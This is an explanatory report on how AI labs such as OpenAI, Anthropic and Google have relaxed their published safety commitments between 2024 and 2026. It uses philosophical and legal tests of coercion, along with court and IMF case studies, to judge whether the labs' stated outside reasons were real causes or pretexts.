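# When AI Labs Relax Safety Commitments: Telling Coercion from Pretext

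## What have AI labs promised, and which promises have they relaxed?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2018 they have made safety commitments, which are public statements about what they will or will not do to limit harm from the technology. Some restrict customers, such as a ban on military use. Others restrict the lab itself, such as a promise to wait until safeguards are ready before releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

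Several labs have since relaxed some of these commitments by removing them, narrowing them, making them conditional or turning them into goals. They usually give a reason, often something outside the company, such as a rival, a government or a more dangerous world. Outsiders then have to work out whether that reason caused the change or the lab wanted it anyway.

### Where the promises appear

Labs make safety commitments in three kinds of document: general principles, usage policies and safety frameworks.

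General principles set out what a company stands for, and senior executives write them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's AI principles in 2018. Employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). OpenAI published a Charter the same year as Google's principles. The Charter promises to assist, rather than compete with, another safety-conscious project close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the company's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026).

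Principles rarely contain a test that an outsider could apply. OpenAI's Charter came closer than most because it suggested a typical trigger for the company's pledge, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though it left the specifics for later (Euronews, 2026). Mission statements are even vaguer, and by 2024 OpenAI's no longer included the word "safely", according to an article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

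A usage policy is a lab's published rules on what customers may do with its models, and the lab can rewrite it at will. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words without announcing it, as the news site The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Labs can also tighten their rules. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, Anthropic moved to stop customers from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. These rules have no effect unless the lab enforces them, and in 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the military ban.

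In a safety framework, a lab explains how it will test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve described safeguards for released models and included provisions for updating the framework.

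Anthropic mostly controls those updates itself. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but no outside party can refuse the change.

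Most of these commitments are voluntary because labs made them before any law required them. Anthropic still described the RSP in December 2026 as "a voluntary framework". President Biden ordered companies to share the results of tests that revealed serious risks, but President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office in 2025. Safety frameworks are now partly governed by law. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that California requires large developers to publish one and to justify material changes, and that the European Union places similar duties on companies that sign its code of practice. Anthropic handles such duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the RSP itself remains voluntary.

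### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the lab names a dangerous capability in advance and states what it will do once a model has it. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, then the lab must add stricter safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). When it released the third version of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had chosen if-then commitments to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. It activated stricter safeguards of this kind, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in May 2025.

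Under a pause commitment, a lab promises that if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, it will stop training or releasing models until they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summed up the entire policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before release for any system with "High" capability, and during development as well for any system with "Critical" capability, the higher of its two thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

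A lab can loosen an if-then rule without deleting it. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its response to a model that can replicate itself and adapt on its own. Crossing that threshold would now trigger more testing and faster preparation instead of stricter safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. OpenAI revised its rules that year to add an exception based on what rivals might do.

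It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models had arrived by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. A less careful lab could use the same uncertainty to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold.

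### The main relaxations, 2024 to 2026

The reasons in the last column but one are the labs' own.

| Date | Lab and document | Promise | Change | Reason the lab gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI, usage policy | No "military and warfare" use | Deleted the phrase; kept a ban on developing or using weapons | Clearer rules, and room to discuss some national security uses | The Intercept |
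| Oct 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Comprehensive testing at three-month intervals | Lengthened the interval to six months and loosened the rules on test methods | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough testing | Anthropic |
| Feb 2025 | Google, AI principles | No AI for weapons designed to hurt people, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed both pledges | Global competition; democracies should lead in AI | Fortune |
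| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models that need them | Replaced this with a general review of thresholds at each upgrade | Capabilities do not fall neatly into levels | Anthropic |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards before release of any high-risk model | Reserved the right to adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The need to respond to shifts among frontier developers | OpenAI |
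| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Treat persuasion as a risk under the framework | Moved persuasion out of the framework | New criteria for tracked risks; other OpenAI rules address persuasion | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | ASL-3 security against most insiders | Excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | The relevant dangers do not depend much on theft by a few employees | Anthropic |
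| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry; promised delay only in certain competitive situations | One lab cannot contain the risk alone; ambiguous tests; a political climate hostile to regulation | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI, principles | Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first | Omitted the pledge | Altman wrote that month of sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds "the ring" of power, which Euronews read as a clue to the document's lower emphasis on AGI | Euronews |
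| Jul 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | Cut the guarantee to at least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | Anthropic |

Anthropic accounts for half of the rows, but this is only weak evidence that it has relaxed more promises than other labs, because its revisions are easy to find. It keeps a public page that lists every version of the RSP and summarizes what changed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no account of any of the four revisions to its framework that Zhu examined.

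Labs also tighten their commitments. Anthropic gave its trustees new powers over outside reviews in April 2026, and Google raised its security requirements for three types of dangerous capability that September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*. But three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced across the industry's safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. A separate outside review reached a similar finding about the leading companies, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, which may tighten or relax its commitments, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

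### Four explanations for a relaxation

A lab may give way to coercion, meaning roughly that somebody threatens it and leaves it no reasonable alternative. Suppose a government threatens to exclude a lab from all public business unless it drops a ban on some use of its models, and the lab drops the ban. The government made the threat and could withdraw it.

No single actor imposes competitive pressure. The lab expects to lose customers, investment or influence if it keeps a commitment that its rivals do not share. Anthropic made this kind of argument in 2026, writing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was describing pressure that it anticipated.

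A lab may honestly change its mind without being pressured, because it learns that a rule does not work or that a danger is smaller than it feared. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for testing less often, based on what it learned from a year of following its own rule.

A pretext is an outside reason that a lab gives for a change it would have made anyway. The reason can still be true. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, which few people would dispute. But to know whether the competition caused the decision, one has to ask what Google would have done without it. A lab's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of its motive. OpenAI has attributed the "evolution" of its approach to national security work to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment. A company could write that whether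 it had sincerely reconsidered or just wanted the contracts.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 cites unreliable tests, competition from rivals and an unfavorable political climate. A threat might also determine when a lab drops a promise, while the lab's own commercial plans determine how much of the promise it drops. In such a case, asking which part of the change the pressure explains makes more sense than choosing a single label for the whole change.

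Why a lab relaxed a promise affects how far anyone should trust its next one, and who can fix the problem. If a government forced the lab to do it, the lab may still keep its promises where no such threat exists, and the fix has to come from the government or from the courts and legislators who can restrain it. If the cause was competition, the next promise will probably last only as long as rivals keep similar ones. Pressing one lab for a firmer promise will then achieve little, and the fix has to come from the industry as a whole or from rules that bind every competitor. Anthropic now favours having third parties judge the safety of all the leading developers. The industry has shown some movement too, with the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace of development in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

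Trust in a lab that honestly changed its mind should depend on whether it shows the evidence that persuaded it. But if the lab used a pretext, its next promise is worth little, because a lab that wants to escape a commitment can nearly always find some outside event to cite. Restraining governments or rivals would not help in that case, so the remedy is up to the lab and the staff, investors and customers who can penalize it for breaking its word.

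Outsiders can do harm by being either too suspicious of relaxed commitments or too accepting of them. If they treat every relaxation as bad faith, labs have a reason to keep promises on paper that they no longer intend to follow. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to do that. But it also raises the concern that other companies might use Anthropic's update as a pretext to weaken their own commitments, even if Anthropic's own reasons were sincere.

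## When does outside pressure count as coercion?

When a lab blames outside pressure for relaxing a commitment, it may mean that somebody threatened it, or only that the commitment had become expensive to keep. Philosophers and courts have developed tests for telling these apart. The tests conflict in some cases that matter to AI labs, but under most of the tests, expense alone is not coercion.

### Threats and offers

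Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces to six conditions. Applied to a lab, they mean that a government coerces it into dropping a promise if and only if:

1. the government aims to stop the lab from keeping the promise;
2. it communicates a claim to the lab;
3. the claim is that if the lab keeps the promise, the government will do something that makes keeping it less attractive than dropping it;
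4. the lab finds the claim credible;
5. the lab drops the promise;
6. part of its reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The word "part" means that a lab can have commercial reasons of its own and still act under coercion, so evidence of mixed motives does not settle whether it was coerced. The fifth condition is more disputed, but most philosophers accept it. On their view, a lab that refuses to give way has faced only attempted coercion.

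These conditions do not yet separate a threat from ordinary bargaining. A robber will hurt you unless you hand over your money, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you hand over your money. We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome of refusing with a baseline, which here is what normally happens to people who keep their money. They normally stay unharmed, so the robber is threatening to make you worse off. They do not normally receive free holidays, so the travel agent is making an offer. Most philosophers hold that threats can coerce and offers cannot.

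The baseline is harder to choose when what usually happens differs from what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands $20 and a disagreeable favor. Morality may require the dealer to sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counted this as a threat too.

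Nozick's solution lets a lab's preference decide what a proposal is compared with, so the lab can present a good deal of lost business as coercion. Suppose a ministry has renewed a lab's contract every year and now makes renewal depend on the lab dropping a ban on military use. The ministry can say that it owes the lab nothing and is making an offer. But the lab would naturally prefer to compare its position with another routine renewal, and by that standard it faces a threat.

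### Wrongful threats and reasonable alternatives

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for current work, sets a stricter two-part test. First, the threat must be wrongful, meaning it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. Second, it must leave the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in, so a threat that is wrongful but trivial does not count as coercion.

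Some summaries leave out the moral element. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on paying volunteers in medical research, describes the first part of the test as leaving someone worse off than they would "otherwise be". The ministry that ends routine renewals might meet that description, but it meets Wertheimer's own wording only if the lab had some right to the renewal.

Whether an alternative is reasonable depends partly on what giving in would involve. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but the threat does not make it acceptable to commit murder. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a threat to break someone's window unless they kill another person. The threat is wrongful interference, but it would hardly reduce the blame for the killing. The test is demanding for AI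 labs because safety commitments protect other people. The threat of losing a large contract might excuse a lab for publishing its test results less often, but it would take a much more serious threat to excuse releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Critics object that Wertheimer's test requires a moral judgment before anyone can identify coercion. Zimmerman argues that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that the test misses this. The test also has trouble with a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot, a legitimate threat that many people would still call coercive. However, Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they cannot directly explain when it reduces blame. Labs usually cite pressure to avoid blame, so Wertheimer's version is more useful here. In this report, coercion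 therefore means a threat by an identifiable party to make the lab worse off than it is entitled to be, which leaves the lab no reasonable alternative to giving way.

Contract law uses similar conditions in its doctrine of economic duress. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a party can cancel an agreement if the other side made an improper threat, the threat induced the agreement, and the victim had no reasonable alternative. Improper threats include threats to commit a crime, to sue in bad faith, or to break an existing contract in violation of the duty of good faith. Hard bargaining alone does not amount to duress. A victim who waits too long to object after the pressure ends can lose the right to cancel.

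In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), New York's highest court applied the doctrine to Loral, which was making radar sets for the US Navy. One of its suppliers threatened to stop delivering parts unless Loral paid more and gave it a further order. Loral contacted the other manufacturers on its approved list, found that none could deliver in time, and agreed. The court ruled that this was duress. Duress law would not release a lab from a promise to the public, since it deals with agreements between the party making the threat and its victim. But a lab that says it had no alternative should be able to offer the kind of evidence Loral had, by listing the alternatives it tried.

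### When government persuasion becomes coercion

A separate body of US law covers government officials who pressure private companies. The First Amendment lets officials argue for their views, even forcefully, but they may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered harmful to young people. The notices mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer later visited to check what the distributor had done in response. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Court found that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and that its compliance was not voluntary.

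The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reproduces long extracts from the opinion. Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, she met privately with executives from the insurance market Lloyd's and raised legal infractions, many of which had nothing to do with the group. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun organizations, and Lloyd's agreed. All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, but the Court did not decide whether they were true. Wikipedia's article on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* reports that the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case in 2025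 after it came back.

Lower courts had been weighing four factors in such cases, which the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

The Supreme Court called these factors helpful guideposts but declined to make them a rigid test. It mainly asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Murthy v. Missouri* a month later, condensed the factors into the official's authority, the nature of the statements and the recipient's reaction.

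Context mattered to the Supreme Court in *Vullo*. Vullo had also sent insurers and banks official letters that encouraged them to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with gun groups. Read alone, such letters might pass for advice. The Second Circuit had sided with Vullo, and the Supreme Court faulted it for considering the allegations in isolation. The Court also looked at minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting, which showed that Lloyd's thought the investigation had turned the gun issue into a regulatory, legal and compliance matter.

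These cases protect speech, and whether a lab's rules for its customers count as speech is a separate legal question. The factors are still useful for judging pressure on a lab, but they focus mainly on what the official did. A court can find that an official made an unlawful threat without finding that the company had no reasonable alternative, whereas Wertheimer and the law of duress require that finding.

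The courts also depart from the view that offers cannot coerce. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court said that both threats and inducements can be coercive, and it accepted the government's argument that "comply and I'll look the other way" is no better than a threat to prosecute. Lloyd's had no right to escape liability for real infractions, so on a moral baseline Vullo's proposal looks like an offer. Kiener describes a group of philosophers whose view supports the Court's result for a different reason. They also count a proposal as illegitimate if it improperly links a legitimate act to an unrelated demand, as blackmail does. On that view, an agency with good grounds to investigate a lab would act wrongly by offering to drop the investigation in return for a change in the lab's usage policy.

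### A ladder of pressure on labs

The table below orders six kinds of pressure roughly from the most to the least compelling. The examples are invented.

| Pressure | Example | Wertheimer's test | Where other accounts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | A court orders a lab to give police access to a restricted model | Not coercion if the order is lawful | Older theories treat law enforcement as a central case of coercion |
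| Threatened penalty | An agency will bar a lab from all public business unless it drops a ban | Coercion if the penalty would wrong the lab and it cannot reasonably hold out | US courts can find a speech violation even if the lab could have held out |
| Condition of a contract | A ministry will buy a model only if it may put it to any lawful use | Normally an offer, because the lab has no right to the sale | May be a threat if the ministry is already a customer, or coercion if the lab depends on it |
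| Loss to rivals | Customers leave for a lab with fewer restrictions | Not coercion, because nobody threatens the lab | Some critics of capitalism say that lack of choice is enough |
| Political climate | Legislators ridicule safety rules and block new ones | Not coercion, because nobody makes a demand with a penalty attached | John Stuart Mill wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" |
| Missed opportunity | A lab's ban keeps it out of a growing defense market | Not coercion, because the lab keeps what it has | Joel Feinberg's theory allows that extremely tempting offers can coerce |

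A lab can be forced to break a promise without being coerced. If it breaks the promise to obey a valid court order, it has an excellent excuse, even though the court has not wronged it. Outsiders can usually check whether the order exists. They should also check how much it covers, because a lab might cite a narrow order while making a much broader change.

The accounts disagree most about contracts. Customers routinely set conditions, and *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, an article on medical ethics, points out that essentially all voluntary agreements have them. According to the article, people can choose voluntarily even in circumstances they would never have wanted, such as when an experimental treatment is their only hope. By that reasoning, a lab that badly needs revenue can still accept a government's terms voluntarily.

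An offer can depend on a threat made elsewhere. Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance to live on while preventing anyone from building boats the islander could use to leave. He calls the offer coercive because the employer is blocking a better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the real coercion lies in the blocking, but either view leads to much the same judgment of a lab's excuse. A ministry that declines to buy from a lab is exercising a customer's choice. If it also pushes other companies to stop dealing with the lab until the lab accepts its terms, it is blocking the lab's alternatives, as the employer blocked the islander's. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in 2026 raised this kind of issue.

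The philosopher Joan McGregor goes further and finds coercion in some markets even when the stronger party hasn't blocked the weaker party's alternatives. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, the stronger party can influence whether some serious harm occurs, and it takes advantage of this. A small lab that depends on one government customer might be coerced in this sense. The largest AI labs would find that harder to claim because they have many customers and investors.

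### Does competition coerce labs?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether markets force people to act. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought that workers without capital have no choice but to sell their labor, and that "where there is no choice there is coercion". Nozick replied that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman quotes both and rejects Nozick's reliance on rights, but he does not think every bad bargain is coercive. If the buyer can do better elsewhere, a seller who raises prices is only making an unattractive proposal.

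Competition between AI labs lacks most of what the main theories of coercion require. A rival that releases a model without safeguards usually wants customers. It isn't trying to make another lab drop a promise, and it doesn't tell that lab what will happen if it keeps the promise. Competitive pressure also has no single source, and according to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or group can coerce. A major investor who says "drop the promise or I will withdraw my money" does make a demand, but normally has the right to stop investing.

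Counting any serious narrowing of options as coercion would make the term too broad to help outsiders distinguish a forced reversal from a chosen one. The legal scholar Robert Hale used a similarly broad definition in 1923, when he argued that property rights are coercive because the state enforces them. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on Hale's argument, replies that the same logic would make a person who refuses to donate a kidney guilty of coercing the patient who needs it.

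The philosopher Waheed Hussain put the complaint about markets better when he argued that they draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgment (described in Franklin-Hall 2025, *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*). Everyone at every lab might think it wiser to slow down and still end up racing. That would be a serious fault in how the industry works, but it would not show that anyone coerced a particular lab into a particular decision.

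### Why pausing alone may not be worth it

The more careful argument from competition is that labs face a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off if all labs paused, but a lab that paused alone would put itself at a disadvantage and achieve little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if all labs race, 9.5% if one lab pauses and 2% if they all pause. Suppose also that a lab values avoiding an otherwise certain catastrophe at 1,000 units, and what it would lose by pausing at 20 units. Each percentage point of risk avoided is then worth 10 units to the lab.

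| What the labs do | Risk | Value of risk avoided | Cost to the lab | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pauses | 9.5% | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| All pause | 2% | 80 | 20 | +60 |

On these numbers, the lab can reasonably say that pausing alone is not worth it, because it would give up 20 units for a benefit of 5. A pause by everyone would be well worth the same loss, so the lab can also sincerely support a general pause while declining to go first.

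But by these numbers, the lab had a choice. It could have paused, and the world would then have been slightly safer. It declined because it put its own loss from pausing at 20 units. Had the loss been 4 units, the same risks would have favored pausing alone. So anyone judging the decision needs to know how the lab arrived at its figure. If most of the 20 units are lost profit, the lab has weighed its investors' money against a danger to everyone else. If it says that pausing was not worth the loss, rather than that it had no choice, people can see that it made a judgment and check it.

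The table also assumes that a pause has no effect on what rivals do. GovAI points out that a pause could credibly signal that a lab takes the risks seriously, and could prompt others to act. If there were a 20% chance that all the other labs would follow, the expected risk after one lab paused would be 8% (an 80% chance of 9.5% plus a 20% chance of 2%). The benefit would rise to 20 units and equal the loss from pausing. A lab might also have options that sacrifice less than a full pause, such as a shorter delay, or a promise to stop if its main rivals do.

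### What if a lab that falls behind loses its influence?

The strongest reply is that the example leaves out the long-term effects of pausing. A lab that pauses may fall behind permanently. It could then lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and governments and other labs might stop listening to it. If less careful companies took its place, its pause could make a catastrophe more likely.

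In the invented example, pausing alone cuts the risk by half a percentage point. The reply succeeds if the lab's loss of influence would later add more than that. If that loss added 2 points, the total risk after a lone pause would be 11.5%, compared with 10% if the lab had kept racing. Even a lab that cared only about safety would then have reason to keep racing.

For that to be true of a real lab, several conditions would have to hold. The lab would have to lose its position by pausing, which is more plausible if the pause lasts a year than if it lasts a few weeks. Its influence would have to depend on being at the frontier, and no one else could be ready to do the same work, not even its own researchers after moving to another lab. The lab would also have to use its influence to reduce risk. Outsiders can look for signs of this, such as a binding minimum for safety spending or serious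 lobbying for rules that would apply to every lab. GovAI argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push for stronger regulation.

A lab that keeps racing today to preserve its influence will have the same reason to race next year, when the models may be more dangerous. Unless it can describe circumstances in which it would stop, its argument allows it to continue whatever the risk. It would then never use its influence for the purpose it gave for preserving it.

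A lab that met all these conditions would have a justification for continuing, which is different from having been unable to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes excuses, such as when an act was beyond someone's control, from justifications, such as when an act was permissible in the circumstances. A lab that races to avoid a worse outcome has deliberately chosen what it considers the lesser evil. Even that defense has limits, since most people would not let a surgeon take a kidney from an unwilling person to save someone else's life. A lab that imposes a risk on the public to prevent a larger one therefore has to defend both its estimates of those risks and its right to make that choice for everyone else.

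## What signals separate a forced reversal from a chosen one?

A lab can face a real threat and still drop a promise for its own reasons. Suppose a government threatens to bar a lab from all government contracts unless it lifts a ban on police use of its models, but the lab's managers had already decided to lift it the following month. The threat may be just as wrongful as one made to an unwilling lab, but it had little effect on the outcome. An outsider who finds a real threat must therefore still determine whether it caused the change.

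The way to tell a forced reversal from a chosen one is to ask whether the lab would have made the same change, at the same time and to the same extent, without the pressure. In the example, the threat explains only the timing. If the lab also opened its models to private security firms, which the government never mentioned, the threat does not explain that part.

Nobody can observe how the lab would have behaved without the threat, and the managers who would know best have reasons to slant their account. Judges and political scientists have dealt with the same problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies to AI labs.

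### Social media companies and the White House

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) depended on whether officials had caused private companies to act. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote that colleagues were "considering our options", and others publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law.

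The Court held by six votes to three that the states and users had no standing to seek an injunction, because they had not shown that officials were likely to make the platforms restrict their posts in the future. The majority based that conclusion partly on what had caused the earlier restrictions. The platforms had acted against similar material long before the officials contacted them. Facebook, for example, announced broader rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. The platforms also kept using their own judgment afterward, and several times told officials that a flagged post did not break their rules.

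The lower court reasoned that because officials had run a pressure campaign and the platforms had suppressed certain views, the campaign was probably at least partly responsible for the platforms' decisions. The majority required more specific evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular person's posts on it.

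Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to meeting that standard. In 2021 a White House official suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. Facebook replied a week later that it had already stopped recommending health groups. About three months after the suggestion, it deleted one of Hines's groups. The majority found the connection weak because Facebook seemed to have acted before the suggestion, and because the official had written about recommendations, not deletion. Facebook had also begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House was involved.

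The decision does not establish that the platforms acted freely. The majority accepted that officials had influenced at least some of the platforms' choices, and it was judging whether the plaintiffs had met their burden of proof. Earlier conduct is also incomplete evidence, since a company that already removes some posts willingly may remove others only because of a threat. Similarly, a lab that was already loosening its rules when a government pressured it may have loosened others only because of that pressure.

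### How courts test an employer's reasons

American employment law has a procedure for testing whether a stated reason is the real one, established in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then joined protests against its hiring practices, including one that blocked roads to its plant. When he reapplied, the company rejected him, citing his unlawful protest.

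The Supreme Court set out three steps. The applicant first shows that discrimination is plausible, for example because he was qualified and the company kept looking for similar workers after rejecting him. The employer then has to give a lawful reason. Finally, the applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext. The Court suggested it would be especially useful to check whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who did comparably serious things. Lower courts have since considered other evidence, including explanations that change over time and departures from an employer's usual procedures.

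Proving that a stated reason is false does not prove what the real reason was. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves an employer's explanation may infer discrimination but does not have to, since the employer might have been covering up a personal grudge. An outsider who catches a lab falsely blaming a government has the same difficulty, because the lab could be hiding that it wanted a contract or that its safeguards do not work.

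### Governments that wanted conditions imposed on them

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, usually in return for unpopular reforms such as higher taxes and lower spending. The conventional view is that governments accept these conditions because they desperately need the money. Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, tested whether some governments instead want the conditions and use the IMF to overcome opposition at home.

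Vreeland began by comparing countries' need for a loan with whether they had an IMF agreement. About 60% of 1,664 country-years (one country observed for one year) fitted the conventional view, in which governments with low currency reserves have agreements and governments with high reserves do not. But in 260 cases a government with relatively high reserves had an agreement, and in 413 cases a government with low reserves did not. He then studied two extreme cases, which his article *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* (2003) selects from a larger set of 7,011 country-years. Uruguay in 1990 had the least need for a loan of any country in a program, and Tanzania in 1983 had the greatest need of any country outside one.

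As soon as he won the election of November 1989, Uruguay's president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, talked of raising taxes and cutting spending, but he had little support for it. He had received 22% of the vote, his party held 40% of the seats in Congress, and unions promised constant strikes. The country had enough foreign currency in 1990 to cover 7.7 months of imports, compared with 3.7 months in the rest of Latin America. Yet within two weeks of taking office, Lacalle announced that he was preparing an IMF agreement.

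The IMF agreement helped Lacalle because he could sign it alone, while Congress could only accept or reject the reforms that followed. Once he signed, rejecting them meant defying the IMF as well as the president, which could frighten off creditors and investors. He began citing the agreement before he signed it. In March he told the public what the program would require, and in July he said he had secured it, but it did not begin until December. The announced goal was to cut the budget deficit to 2.5% of national income, but Uruguay finished the year with a surplus of 0.37%.

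In Tanzania, by contrast, President Julius Nyerere's government refused the IMF's demands, which included devaluing the currency by 50% to 60%, freezing wages and removing import controls. The government held out until 1986, although its reserves at times fell to zero and investment dropped from 11.8% to 8.9% of national income.

Vreeland acknowledges that two extreme cases can show that something happens but not how often. He also ran a statistical analysis of 1,024 country-years in 79 countries, estimating the government's decision and the IMF's decision separately. When he let reserves and budget deficits affect both decisions, large deficits predicted that governments would seek an agreement, and low reserves predicted that the IMF would grant one. Governments were also more likely to seek agreements when more parties or legislative chambers could block their policies, as one would expect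 if they wanted help against opponents.

This statistical evidence is less secure than the Uruguay case. The data show whether an agreement existed, but not which side refused when there was none. To separate the two decisions, a researcher has to assume that certain factors affect only one side. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, warn that the results are only as sound as those assumptions. They also describe later work by Stone in which borrowing countries seemed to want as few conditions as possible. Even Uruguay, which did not need the IMF's money, had high foreign debt and inflation of 112.5% in 1990, so Lacalle's reasons for reform were not only ideological.

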